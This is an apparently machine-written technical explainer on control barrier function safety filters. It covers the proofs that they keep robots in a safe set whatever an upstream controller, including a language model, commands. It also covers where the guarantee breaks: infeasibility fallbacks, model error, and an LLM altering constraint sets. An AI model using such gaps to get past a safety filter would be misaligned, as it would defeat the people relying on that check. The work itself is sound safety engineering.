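# Why control barrier function safety guarantees do not depend on the upstream controller

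## The safe set, the barrier function and the filter

A control barrier function (CBF) is a mathematical function that engineers use to keep a machine, such as a robot, a car or an aircraft, inside a set of states they consider safe. It is most often used in a safety filter, a short program that sits between the upstream controller, which proposes commands, and the motors or brakes that carry them out. The upstream controller can be a pilot, a conventional program, a policy that a neural network learned from data, or a language model. The filter passes through unchanged any command that satisfies an inequality and replaces any other command with the nearest one that satisfies it.

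Control theorists claim that, as long as certain assumptions hold, this arrangement keeps the machine in the safe set no matter what the upstream controller commands. The claim depends on a few definitions, which can be introduced with the example of a robot driving towards a wall.

### State, input and model

The state x is the list of numbers needed to predict what the system does next. The input u is the list of numbers a controller can choose. For a simple robot, the state is one number, its distance d from the wall in metres, and the input is its forward speed in metres per second. The distance shrinks at that speed, so d' = −u, where the prime means the rate of change over time.

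Most work on CBFs uses a control-affine model:

x' = f(x) + g(x)u

The drift f(x) is how the state moves when the input is zero, and g(x) is how strongly, and in which direction, each input pushes the state. Both can be nonlinear in x, but u enters only linearly, which later makes the filter quick to compute. The simple robot has f = 0 and g = −1. A robot that takes acceleration commands has two state variables, distance d and speed v, with d' = −v and v' = u. Its drift is not zero, since a moving robot keeps moving when the commanded acceleration is zero. The admissible set U is the set of inputs that the actuators can deliver.

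### The safe set

Suppose the robot has to stay at least half a metre from the wall. The designer writes this as a function, h(x) = d − 0.5, where d is the robot's distance from the wall in metres. The function is positive when the robot is farther away than the limit, zero at the limit and negative when it is too close. The safe set C contains all states with h(x) ≥ 0.

A set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it for as long as the trajectory exists, since some equations have solutions that run off to infinity in finite time. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, an overview of the field, define safety as forward invariance of C. This definition is narrow. Even if C is invariant, the robot can still do damage if half a metre is too short a distance or if h leaves out a glass door.

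A designer also cannot make every set invariant. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which has not hit anything yet but will. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that currently breaks no rule, from the safe set, which contains only states from which the system can keep obeying the rules. For the robot with acceleration commands, the difference is the stopping distance. If the brakes can slow it at a rate b, it needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, and a sensible choice while it moves forwards is h = d − 0.5 − v²/(2b).

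### Why h may fall inside the set and not at its edge

By the chain rule, the rate of change of h along the dynamics is

h' = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u

where L_f h, a Lie derivative, is the gradient of h multiplied by f, and L_g h is the gradient multiplied by g. The first term is what the drift does to h. The second is a row of numbers, one for each input, which measure how much a unit of that input raises h. The simple robot has L_f h = 0 and L_g h = −1, so h' = −u.

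One way to keep h from going negative is to require h' ≥ 0 everywhere. For the robot that means u ≤ 0, so it could never move towards the wall, even from the far side of the room. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, object to earlier formulations because such a requirement traps the system in every smaller set {h ≥ c} it enters, when safety only requires it to stay in C.

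A filter can also do nothing until h = 0 and then switch to a known safe controller. This is permissive, but the input can change abruptly. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, simulated an inverted pendulum while the desired torque swung between its two limits for six seconds. A filter that switched at the edge of its safe set kept the pendulum safe, but the torque chattered. Their CBF filter removed the chatter, leaving only the jumps already in the desired torque.

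The CBF filter gets its smoother behaviour from a requirement that tightens gradually. This is the barrier condition:

h' ≥ −α(h)

The function α is extended class-K, meaning that it is continuous and strictly increasing, is defined for negative as well as positive arguments, and satisfies α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh with a constant γ > 0. Deep inside C, where h is large, the right-hand side, −α(h), is very negative and h may fall quickly. The permitted rate of decrease shrinks closer to the edge and reaches zero at h = 0, where h cannot fall at all. If a disturbance pushes the state outside C, −α(h) is positive and h must rise. Wabersich and colleagues compare the effect to braking.

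For the simple robot with γ = 0.8 per second, the barrier condition becomes a speed limit, u ≤ 0.8(d − 0.5). The robot may drive at 2 m/s when it is three metres from the wall and at 0.4 m/s when it is one metre away, and it has to stop at half a metre. If the upstream controller always demands full speed, the robot drives exactly at the limit, and its distance to the half-metre mark halves about every 0.87 seconds without reaching zero. A larger γ would let the robot stay fast until it is closer to the wall and then brake harder, but the robot would stay in the same safe set.

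With acceleration commands, L_f h = −v and L_g h = −v/b, so for v > 0 the condition becomes u ≤ b(γh/v − 1). When h is large compared with v, the robot may still accelerate. At the edge of the safe set, where h = 0, the bound is u ≤ −b, which is full braking.

### The CBF and the allowed input set

So far h has only been a candidate. It is a control barrier function if, at every relevant state, some admissible input satisfies the barrier condition. In symbols, for some extended class-K function α and all x in a region D that contains C,

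sup over u in U of [L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u] ≥ −α(h(x))

The inputs that qualify at a state x make up the allowed input set:

K(x) = {u in U : L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0}

Apart from some technicalities about the supremum, a function is therefore a CBF exactly when K(x) is never empty, a property called feasibility. Wabersich and colleagues use a strict inequality in the definition, which leaves a little slack at every state and helps to prove that the filtered input varies continuously with the state. Feasibility can be hard to establish when the input is tightly limited. When it holds, a theorem by Ames and co-authors guarantees that any sufficiently regular controller that always picks its input from K(x) keeps the system in C.

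The definition of K(x) contains the state, the model, h, α and the actuator limits. It does not contain the upstream controller.

### The filter as a quadratic program

The safety filter takes the nominal command u_nom, the input the upstream controller asks for, and looks for the closest member of K(x):

minimise ½‖u − u_nom‖² over u, subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

This is a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and standard solvers can solve small ones in milliseconds or less. The constraint is linear in u because the model is control-affine. Any linear actuator limits become additional constraints.

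With one barrier constraint and no actuator limits, a solver is unnecessary. Write a for the column vector L_g h(x)ᵀ, and let

η = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u_nom + α(h(x))

be the margin by which the nominal command satisfies the barrier condition. Now write the filtered input as u = u_nom + w, where w is the correction. The constraint turns into η + aᵀw ≥ 0, and the task is to find the shortest w that meets it.

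If η ≥ 0, the shortest correction is w = 0 and the command goes through untouched. If η < 0, the correction has to satisfy aᵀw ≥ −η. Since aᵀw is never larger than ‖a‖‖w‖, the length of w must be at least −η/‖a‖, and w attains that length only when it points along a. Both cases fit in one formula:

u = u_nom + [max(0, −η)/‖a‖²] a

If a = 0, the input has no influence on h at that instant. The CBF property then ensures η ≥ 0, so the filter makes no correction. *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* (2025) derives the same expression for a robot with a single obstacle from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard optimality conditions for constrained problems. Kiss, Mestres and colleagues (2026) give the version for a scalar input in *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* and divide the state space into an inactive zone (η ≥ 0) and an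 active zone (η < 0). In the active zone, the filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies the constraint, so the constraint holds with equality and h' = −α(h).

For the simple robot, the formula reduces to u = min(u_nom, 0.8(d − 0.5)). If the upstream controller outputs 1.5 m/s at a distance of one metre, the margin is η = −1.5 + 0.4 = −1.1, so the filter subtracts 1.1 m/s and sends 0.4 m/s.

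Real machines usually have several constraints, such as one for each part of an arm that might hit something. Closed-form solutions for filters with one or two constraints have been known for some time, and *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) extends them to any number of constraints, provided the program is feasible and the active constraints are linearly independent.

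However many constraints the program has, u_nom appears only in the objective, which explains most of the safety guarantee's independence from the upstream controller. A single barrier constraint divides the input space with a flat boundary, and the filter projects u_nom onto the permitted side. A different nominal command changes the starting point of the projection, but it cannot move the boundary or make the permitted side empty.

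### From Nagumo to the modern condition

The edge condition is much older than the filter. Mitio Nagumo published it in German in 1942, and *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) provides an English version. Nagumo wrote the set as φ ≤ 0, so his φ is −h in the notation used here. He proved that if h is strictly increasing along the dynamics wherever h = 0, no solution that starts in the set leaves it. He also distinguished sets in which at least one solution can remain from sets that no solution can leave, which matters when the equations allow more than one solution from the same starting point.

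The modern textbook form is that C is forward invariant if and only if h' ≥ 0 at every point of its edge. This equivalence requires the gradient of h to be nonzero on the edge. For example, if h = (d − 0.5)³ for the robot, the safe set is the same as before, but h' = 0 at the edge at any speed, so a robot going straight through would pass the test. Ames and colleagues point out in the 2019 overview that the earlier journal paper had used the gradient condition without stating it.

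In the 2000s, researchers introduced barrier certificates to verify hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switching. A barrier certificate is a function whose sign separates the initial states from the unsafe ones and whose rate of change proves that no trajectory crosses between them. It verifies a system whose controller is already fixed. The first extension to systems with a free input required some u with h' ≥ 0, which kept the condition too strict. According to Wabersich and colleagues, the accompanying controller also had a fixed structure that could not take an outside command, so it was unsuitable as a filter.

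Ames and co-authors developed the modern CBF in papers published between 2014 and 2017. Their first version used a reciprocal function such as B = 1/h, which goes to infinity at the edge of C. Infinite values are awkward on an embedded computer, and B is of no use once the state is outside C. The 2016 paper also presented a version that uses h itself, with the condition h' ≥ −α(h). Researchers in viability theory, an older branch of mathematics about which sets a controlled system can remain in, had already considered the special case h' ≥ −h. The CBF papers added the general α and the quadratic program, which takes an outside command as an input.

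The barrier condition is stronger than Nagumo's, but every closed and bounded invariant set still satisfies it for some α. To show this, Ames and colleagues take, for each r ≥ 0, the fastest rate at which h falls among the states with 0 ≤ h ≤ r. This rate is finite because the set is bounded, and Nagumo's theorem ensures that h does not fall at r = 0, so a suitable α always exists. They also give an unbounded invariant set for which no α works.

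### Controllers that nobody can verify

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, an episode Hobbs and colleagues use to open their tutorial. The system used a fixed recovery manoeuvre rather than a CBF, but the two methods are related, and the system did not need a model of pilot behaviour.

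Engineers would like the same convenience with learned controllers, whose safe behaviour often cannot be proved. Hobbs and colleagues argue that a more complex controller does not make the filter harder to check, and that engineers do not have to repeat the check when the controller changes. They add that engineers using a filter still need some confidence in the controller.

In their survey *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) describe language models in control systems as slow, random and prone to plausible errors, with no stability properties of their own. They recommend using the model as a supervisor above a fast, certified control loop and passing all its outputs through runtime filters. However, they also allow the model to adjust both goals and constraint sets. The projection argument covers only what enters through u_nom, so it does not cover changes the model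 makes to h.

Some experiments give the model more direct control. In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025), a general-purpose OpenAI model drove a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot3. A filter checked the model's commands by predicting the set of positions the robot could reach, a related method that does not use a CBF. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites several CBF filters on vision-language-action policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motions.

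Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, added such a filter to a pretrained policy for a robot arm, with five constraints covering the gripper, wrist and forearm. The filter acts only on the commanded motion, so it does not depend on how the policy works internally. In simulations with six patterns of hazard motion, the share of episodes with a collision fell from 65.62% to 27.27%. The theorem would guarantee zero collisions given a fixed hazard, exact knowledge of state and geometry, a safe start, and a program that is feasible and runs in continuous time. The deployed arm used estimated geometry, a hazard position refreshed every fifth control step, and commands held constant between updates. When the program had no solution, the software executed the policy's unmodified command.

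## The invariance proof and where the upstream command drops out

The safety filter's guarantee comes from a short theorem, which Ames and colleagues present in their 2019 overview as the main result about CBFs. Suppose that h is continuously differentiable, is a CBF on a region D containing the safe set C, and has a nonzero gradient wherever h = 0. Then any Lipschitz continuous controller u(x) with values in K(x) keeps C forward invariant. It also makes C asymptotically stable in D, so a trajectory starting slightly outside C stays near it and approaches it over time.

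A controller is Lipschitz continuous if its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the state, which rules out jumps. If f and g are also Lipschitz, the equation x' = f(x) + g(x)u(x) has exactly one solution from each starting state, at least for a short time.

The theorem is about the input that reaches the actuators and does not involve a nominal command. Applying it to a filter requires showing that the filter's output lies in K(x) whatever the upstream controller sends.

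### From the filter's output to a bound on h

For any state x in C and any nominal command u_nom, the filter projects u_nom onto K(x). If U is closed and convex, so is K(x), because the barrier condition is linear in u, and a nonempty closed convex set has exactly one point closest to any given point. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) gives the same reason in optimisation terms, noting that the program has a unique solution at every state in C because its objective is strongly convex and its constraints are affine. The filter therefore always returns exactly one input, which lies in K(x).

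The nominal command plays no part after this point. Membership in K(x) is just the barrier condition, so if h(t) stands for the value of h at time t along the trajectory,

h'(t) ≥ −α(h(t))

The rest of the proof concerns only the number h(t), however complicated the machine and the upstream controller are. It uses the comparison lemma, a standard tool for differential inequalities. Let w(t) be the solution of w' = −α(w) with w(0) = h(0). This w always falls at the fastest rate the barrier condition permits. By the lemma, h(t) ≥ w(t) for as long as both exist.

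When α(h) = γh, the lemma takes one line to prove. The derivative of e^(γt)h(t) is e^(γt)(h' + γh), which the barrier condition makes nonnegative. So e^(γt)h(t) never drops below its initial value h(0), and

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt)

*Characterizing Safety*, by Konda, Ames and Coogan, gives a full proof for a general α. It compares h with a curve r that starts a small amount ε below w and whose rate of change at each value is ε lower than w's at the same value. At the start, h is above r. If h ever met r, then at the first meeting h would have to be falling at least as fast as r. But the two would have the same value there, so the barrier condition would make h's rate of change greater than r's by at least ε. They therefore never meet. Letting ε shrink to zero moves r up to w, which gives the lemma.

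The last step is to check that w cannot become negative. At w = 0 its rate of change is −α(0) = 0, and for negative w the rate is positive, so w cannot fall below zero. With a linear α, w approaches zero but never reaches it. With α(h) = 2√h for positive h, w falls from 1 to zero in one second and then stays there. In both cases h(t) ≥ w(t) ≥ 0, so the state is in C.

Konda and colleagues show that this last step needs care when α is replaced with a less well-behaved function. The equation w' = −3w^(2/3), started at zero, has two solutions, among others: w = 0 and w = −t³. Someone who noticed only the constant solution would wrongly conclude that a set is invariant. Konda and colleagues therefore compare h with the lowest solution. An extended class-K function avoids the problem because it changes sign at zero, so w increases whenever it is negative.

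### The proof by contradiction

The result can also be proved without a lemma. Assume the barrier condition holds in an open region D around C, so it also covers states just outside the safe set. Suppose a trajectory starts in C and h later becomes negative. Since h changes continuously, there is a time t₁ at which h is negative and the state has only just left C, so it is still in D. Let t₀ be the last time before t₁ at which h was zero.

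Between t₀ and t₁, h is negative, so −α(h) is positive and the barrier condition forces h to increase. Since h is zero at t₀, it cannot then be negative at t₁. This contradicts the choice of t₁, so the trajectory never leaves the safe set.

The calculation outside C also explains the stability part of the theorem. Ames and colleagues (2016) define a function that equals zero in C and −h outside it, and observe that it decreases along every trajectory outside C. It is a Lyapunov function, the usual tool for proving that a system settles towards a point or a set.

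The contradiction proof fails if the condition holds only inside C. Konda and colleagues give a counterexample with x' = −1 and h = x³, where the system moves left at constant speed and leaves C, the set x ≥ 0. For x ≥ 0, h' = −3x², which equals −α(h) if α(h) = 3h^(2/3) for h ≥ 0. The barrier condition therefore holds everywhere in C, but the system still leaves. The condition fails outside C, where it would require h to rise but h keeps falling.

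The gradient assumption in the theorem also deals with this problem, by excluding functions such as x³. An engineer needs either that assumption or a barrier condition imposed on an open region. Mestres and Cortés (2024), in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, keep the gradient assumption and impose the barrier condition only on C. Their proof then applies Nagumo's theorem, since h' ≥ −α(0) = 0 at the edge of C. Konda and colleagues drop the gradient assumption and impose the condition on an open region.

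### The order of the quantifiers

None of these proofs contains a hypothesis about how the upstream controller chooses u_nom. Written out with its quantifiers, the result for the filter is:

There is a choice of h, α and filter that guarantees h(x(t)) ≥ 0 for every nominal command, every initial state in C and every time t at which the solution exists.

The designer fixes h, α and the filter before considering the upstream controller. Reversing the order would give a much weaker guarantee, that for every upstream controller some filter keeps the system safe. An engineer relying on this would have to study the controller before building the filter, and start again whenever somebody retrained the controller.

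The statement fixes the filter before it introduces the upstream controller, so the filter cannot depend on that controller. The upstream controller can depend on everything fixed before it, so the result holds even against an opponent who has read the filter's source code and knows h, α and the model exactly.

Engineers who build such filters for spacecraft use this independence to assign the task to the upstream controller and safety to the filter, as in *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (2024) and *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024).

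The upstream controller may change during a run. Ahmad and Leahy (2026), in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads*, consider filtered controllers that run in sequence and share a barrier function but may have different nominal commands. Each switch happens at a state inside the safe set, so the theorem applies to the next controller as well, and the whole sequence is safe.

The barrier function can also change along with the controller. Suppose the system x' = u, with speeds up to 1, should stay between 0 and 1. The first controller runs for two seconds with a nominal command of u = 1 and a filter that enforces only x ≥ 0. Starting from 0.5, the system reaches 2.5. The filter never intervenes because its constraint doesn't include the upper limit.

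Ahmad and Leahy compared two ways of enforcing barriers in 3,000 simulated runs of a wheeled robot, with two to five barriers and two to six successive controllers. When each controller enforced only one barrier in turn, fewer than 10% of runs with six controllers were safe, regardless of the number of barriers. When all controllers enforced a single smooth function combining the barriers, every run was safe. The simulations held each input constant for 0.02 seconds, which the continuous-time theorem does not cover, so the combined function included a small margin to absorb the error.

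### All safe velocities at once

The statement about every nominal command can also do without commands altogether. Collect all the velocities that the system can have at state x when its input is in K(x), and write

x' ∈ f(x) + g(x)K(x)

This is a differential inclusion, which gives a set of permitted velocities at each state instead of the single velocity an ordinary differential equation prescribes. At any moment, a trajectory may use any velocity in the set for its current state. For a robot with two motors, the set at a given position might contain every velocity that does not approach an obstacle too fast.

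An upstream controller connected to the filter can only select inputs from K(x). It can select any of them, because the filter outputs the point in K(x) closest to the command it receives, so a command already in K(x) passes through unchanged. The trajectories that all possible upstream controllers can produce are therefore the trajectories of the inclusion, and the safety claim is that none of them leaves C.

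*Strong Invariance Using Control Barrier Functions* (Usevitch, Garg and Panagou, 2020) defines strong invariance as the property that every trajectory starting in C stays in C. It describes the differential inclusion as a common way to treat all trajectories of a controlled system simultaneously. Nagumo distinguished a weaker property, that at least one trajectory can stay in C. This would be enough for a designer who also chose the commands, but it gives no guarantee when an upstream controller might pick one of the other trajectories.

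At a state inside C, every velocity is harmless for an instant. At the edge, assuming a nonzero gradient, the harmless velocities are those that point inwards or along the edge, and they form a half-space. Usevitch and colleagues use the theorem that, for a sufficiently regular inclusion, a set is strongly invariant exactly when every permitted velocity at every state in the set is harmless in this sense. The barrier condition at h = 0 ensures this for states at the edge of C.

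The proof obtains the regularity by shrinking K(x) slightly, keeping only inputs that lie at least a small distance inside it. It then shows that any measurable input with values in the shrunken set keeps C invariant, provided that the safe set and the inputs are bounded and K(x) has enough room for the shrinking. Measurability is a very weak requirement that allows inputs to jump.

The standard filter does not meet the conditions of this result, because whenever it corrects a command, it returns a point on the boundary of K(x), which the shrunken set excludes. A designer could project onto the shrunken set instead, or use the proof by contradiction, which applies to the full K(x) for any trajectory that exists, as long as the barrier condition also holds just outside C.

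### A robot, a wall and three upstream controllers

An example with one state illustrates the whole argument. A robot at distance x from a wall starts at x = 1 metre. This time the input is its velocity away from the wall, so x' = u, and a command of −10 m/s means driving towards the wall at 10 m/s. The safe set is x ≥ 0, with h = x, and the designer chooses α(h) = 2h. The robot can reach any velocity instantly.

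The barrier condition is u ≥ −2x, and the filter is

u = max(u_nom, −2x)

Whatever u_nom is, the maximum is at least −2x. So x' ≥ −2x, the derivative of e^(2t)x is never negative, and

x(t) ≥ e^(−2t)

The robot is at least 37 cm from the wall after half a second, at least 13.5 cm after one second and at least 1.8 cm after two. The bound shrinks towards zero but stays positive.

If the upstream controller constantly sends −10 m/s, the unfiltered robot hits the wall after a tenth of a second. The filter keeps the velocity from going below −2x, which stays between −2 and 0 m/s throughout the approach. The filter therefore always overrides the command, so x' = −2x and the distance is e^(−2t).

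Suppose the upstream controller tosses a coin every tenth of a second and sends +10 m/s for heads or −10 m/s for tails. On heads, the robot moves one metre away from the wall. On tails, it moves towards the wall, and the filter limits its speed to 2x if it is closer than five metres. If the robot starts at 1 metre and the tosses are heads then tails, it moves to 2 metres and then back to 1.64 metres. Because x' ≥ −2x holds for both heads and tails, the bound holds for every sequence of tosses, including an endless run of tails, without any calculation of probabilities.

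An opponent that reads the state can base its command on the robot's position, the time and everything that has happened so far. It might try to get past the filter by making the robot retreat first, since the permitted speed grows with distance. If the robot drives away at 10 m/s for 0.3 seconds, it is 4 metres from the wall and may then approach at 8 m/s. But the permitted speed falls as the robot approaches, so the closest it can get at time t from then on is 4e^(−2(t−0.3)), or about 7.3e^(−2t). This is more than seven times farther away than if the opponent had sent −10 m/s all along.

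In this example, no strategy is more dangerous than the constant command, even though that command does not depend on the state. The lowest velocity available at each distance is −2x, and the constant command produces it at every instant.

### Why safety shown for one policy does not carry over

Without a filter, any evidence that a policy k is safe is specific to k. Engineers might run the policy many times and count the collisions, or they might prove that C is invariant for the closed loop x' = f(x) + g(x)k(x). If someone then replaces k, the closed loop is a different system, and the earlier evidence does not show that it is safe.

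In the wall example, a small change in the policy is enough to cause a collision. Policy A commands u = −3(x − 0.2). Starting one metre from the wall, the robot slows down and settles 20 cm away, so it would pass any number of tests from that start. Policy B commands u = −3(x + 0.2), which differs from A by 1.2 m/s at every position. From the same start, it drives the robot into the wall after 0.6 seconds. A record of A's runs, however long, contains no information about B's collision.

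With the filter, both policies are safe for the same reason, and nobody has to examine either formula to show it. The filter slows the robot under policy A while it is more than 60 cm from the wall, then passes A's commands through unchanged, so the robot stops at 20 cm as before. A would have stopped safely without the early correction, but the filter has no information about A's later commands. Policy B commands too much speed at every distance, and with the filter the robot's distance from the wall shrinks as e^(−2t).

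*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that different nominal controllers can behave differently under a filter, and that a nominal controller which would bring the system to its target from anywhere may no longer do so once the filter modifies its commands. Individual policies therefore still need to be tested for whether they can finish a task under the filter, even though the invariance of C carries over from one policy to the next.

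### What the proof uses

The proof assumes nothing about the upstream controller. Among its other assumptions is h(0) ≥ 0, so the system must be in the safe set when the filter takes over. If the system starts outside the safe set but in D, the comparison lemma gives a weaker result. If the robot started half a metre on the wrong side of the line, where h = −0.5, the bound would be h(t) ≥ −0.5e^(−2t). The violation would shrink to less than 7 cm within a second, but it might never reach zero. Ames and colleagues consider this return towards C useful in practice because noise and modelling errors can push a real system out.

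The projection step requires K(x) to be nonempty at every state the system reaches. If K(x) is empty, there is no closest safe input, and the actuators receive whatever the programmer chose as a fallback. In their simulations, Ahmad and Leahy also tested a filter that imposed all the barriers as separate constraints. When no input satisfied them all, this filter passed on the nominal command, clipped to the actuator limits, so the input again depended on the upstream controller. With five barriers and six successive controllers, only 58% of runs were safe.

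The inequality h' ≥ −α(h) must hold for the true rate of change of h. The filter computes this rate from a model and a measured state, and the proof assumes both are exact. If a disturbance w acts on the system, h' contains an extra term that the filter's calculation omits. Hobbs and colleagues describe robust CBFs, for which a single input satisfies the barrier condition for every disturbance in a given set W. The quantifiers are in the same order as before. The filter must select u without access to w, and the result then holds for every w in W.

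The inequality also has to hold at almost every instant, meaning that the exceptions add up to zero time. The proofs allow these exceptions because they depend on how changes in h add up over time, and isolated instants contribute nothing to the total. For example, a robot whose command flips every tenth of a second has no well-defined velocity at the moments of the flip, but the bound x ≥ e^(−2t) still holds. The proofs do not cover an input that satisfies the condition at each update of a digital controller but violates it in between, because the gaps between updates make up nearly all of the time.

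Finally, the trajectory has to exist, which a CBF does not ensure by itself. Mestres and Cortés note that even when h is a CBF, there may be no locally Lipschitz controller with values in K(x), because the smallest input that satisfies the barrier condition can grow without limit as the state changes. Ames and colleagues add in the 2016 paper that if a solution exists for some time, the theorem guarantees that it stays in C only until it ends, and does not guarantee that it continues.

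Parts of the state that h does not restrict can also diverge. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) examines systems in which the filter enforces its constraint correctly and, in doing so, makes some internal part of the state diverge.

In the example of the robot at the wall, the upstream controller can make the solution end early. Suppose it commands u = x². The robot then moves away from the wall, so the filter never intervenes, and x(t) = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite after one second. The value of h is positive the whole time and the theorem is true, but its guarantee covers only that second. Any fixed limit on the robot's speed removes the problem, because the robot then cannot get infinitely far away in finite time.

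## Discontinuous, random and hostile commands

The textbook theorem assumes that the filtered controller is Lipschitz continuous in the state, but with many upstream controllers it is not. A pilot may jerk the stick, a program may switch modes, and a language model may give different answers to the same question. Some of the most dangerous commands involve jumps, so a theorem that excluded jumps would not cover them.

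A robot moves along a corridor with walls at x = −1 and x = 1. It controls its velocity directly, so x' = u, and can move at up to 10 m/s in either direction. The designer chooses h = 1 − x² and α(h) = 2h. Then h' = −2xu, and the barrier condition becomes xu ≤ 1 − x². In the right half of the corridor, the robot may move right at no more than (1 − x²)/x, which is 1.5 m/s at x = 0.5. The left half is the mirror image. An opponent who wants a collision sends +10 m/s when x is positive and −10 m/s when x is negative, so the command jumps by 20 m/s at the centre of the corridor.

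The Lipschitz assumption ensures that the closed-loop equation has exactly one solution. The inequality h' ≥ −α(h) does not depend on this assumption. Dropping the assumption therefore requires a definition of solution that still applies when the input jumps, and a proof that h satisfies the inequality along every such solution.

### Jumps in time

The easiest case is a command that depends only on time, such as a recorded stick movement. In *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, a tutorial on their own work, Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023) state the invariance theorem for inputs that are piecewise continuous in time and Lipschitz in the state. They call the nominal command the reference input and describe it as "often designed without any regard to constraints".

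This version already covers any upstream controller that runs on a computer, because such a controller updates its command a finite number of times in any finite period and holds it constant between updates. While the command is constant, the filter's output depends only on x. If that dependence is Lipschitz, the equation has exactly one solution until the next update, and the state at the end of each interval is the starting state for the next.

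The filter's quadratic program determines whether its output is Lipschitz in x. *Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers* (Mestres, Allibhoy and Cortés, 2023) shows that the output is Lipschitz for a system with a single input if the program's data are smooth and some input strictly satisfies every constraint. With several inputs, the output may not be Lipschitz even under these conditions.

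Mathematicians also allow commands that are merely measurable in time, which can jump infinitely often in a second. The system then has a Carathéodory solution, an absolutely continuous curve x(t) that satisfies the equation at almost every instant. Absolutely continuous means that the change in x over any period equals the integral of its derivative. Ordinary continuity would not be enough, because a bound on the derivative at almost every instant would not limit how far the curve moves. The Cantor function, for example, is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1, yet its derivative is zero at almost every instant.

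If x(t) is absolutely continuous and h is continuously differentiable, then h(x(t)) is also absolutely continuous. The proof by contradiction applies unchanged because it only requires the time derivative of h(x(t)) to be positive at almost every instant while h is negative.

The theorem by Usevitch and colleagues for measurable inputs, which keeps the input at least a small distance γ inside K(x), needs more assumptions. The admissible inputs must form a bounded polytope with a nonempty interior, and the safe set must be compact (closed and bounded). The functions f, g and α and the gradient of h must be locally Lipschitz. The function h must also be a strict CBF, meaning that at every state on the boundary of C, some admissible input makes h increase, whereas an ordinary CBF only requires one that keeps h from decreasing.

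Strictness ensures that K(x) has an interior at the edge of C. To guarantee safety at all times, the theorem requires K(x) to contain a ball of some fixed radius larger than γ at every state x in a bounded open region containing C. If K(x) has no interior at some states in C, the theorem guarantees safety only until the trajectory reaches one of them.

The corridor meets these assumptions. At the right wall, K(x) contains velocities from −10 to 0 m/s, and with γ = 0.1 the shrunken set contains velocities from −9.9 to −0.1 m/s. A filter that projects onto the shrunken set therefore makes the robot retreat at 0.1 m/s or more at the wall. Under a constant command to drive right, the robot settles where (1 − x²)/x = 0.1, about five centimetres short of the wall. Using the theorem for measurable inputs thus keeps the robot farther from the wall than the ordinary filter, which would let it get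 arbitrarily close.

### Jumps in the state

Feedback that is discontinuous in the state can leave the equation without a solution in the usual sense. Suppose a policy tries to hold the corridor robot at x = 0.3 by commanding +10 m/s when the robot is to the left of that point and −10 m/s otherwise. At x = 0.3 the robot should move left, but everywhere to the left its velocity points right. A real robot would move back and forth around 0.3 with an average velocity near zero.

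The Russian mathematician Aleksei Filippov based his definition of a solution on this average. Jimenez Cortes, Thitsa and Coogan, in *Discontinuous Barrier Functions for Piecewise Continuous Dynamics*, define a Filippov solution as an absolutely continuous curve whose velocity, at almost every instant, belongs to a set built from the velocities at nearby states. To build the set, one takes the velocities in a small ball around the state, ignores any set of states with zero volume, adds all averages and limits, and lets the ball shrink to a point. Just left of 0.3, the filter reduces the command of +10 to about 3.03 m/s. The Filippov set at 0.3 therefore contains every velocity from −10 to about 3.03 m/s, including zero, so standing still there is a solution.

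For safety, the question is whether the averages and limits still satisfy the barrier condition. Take a sequence of states xᵢ approaching x, with velocities vᵢ that approach a limit v. For every i,

∇h(xᵢ)·vᵢ ≥ −α(h(xᵢ))

Since ∇h, h and α are continuous, the inequality survives the limit, and ∇h(x)·v ≥ −α(h(x)). Now take two such limits, v and w, and average them with weights λ and 1 − λ. The left-hand side is linear in the velocity, so

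∇h(x)·(λv + (1 − λ)w) ≥ −λα(h(x)) − (1 − λ)α(h(x)) = −α(h(x))

Every velocity in the Filippov set therefore satisfies the barrier condition. At x = 0.3, the filter permits velocities up to 3.03 m/s, so no average of permitted velocities can exceed that limit.

The set of permitted velocities must be convex, meaning that any average of permitted velocities is also permitted. If a rule let a robot pass an obstacle on the left or right but forbade driving straight at it, an upstream controller could alternate quickly between the two permitted commands, which average to straight ahead, and drive the robot into the obstacle. The set permitted by the barrier condition is convex because it is a half-space.

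In *Safety-Critical Control of Discontinuous Systems with Nonsmooth Safe Sets*, Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortes (2024) prove that no Filippov solution leaves the safe set C if the closed loop has a Filippov solution from every state in C and the barrier condition holds for the Filippov velocities in a neighbourhood of the boundary of C. The controller does not have to be continuous. In *Exact-Safe MPPI*, Coker and Cui (2026) prove a similar result for a filter based on a quadratic program, assuming that the program is feasible in a neighbourhood of the safe set and that its output is measurable and locally bounded. Actuator limits keep the output bounded.

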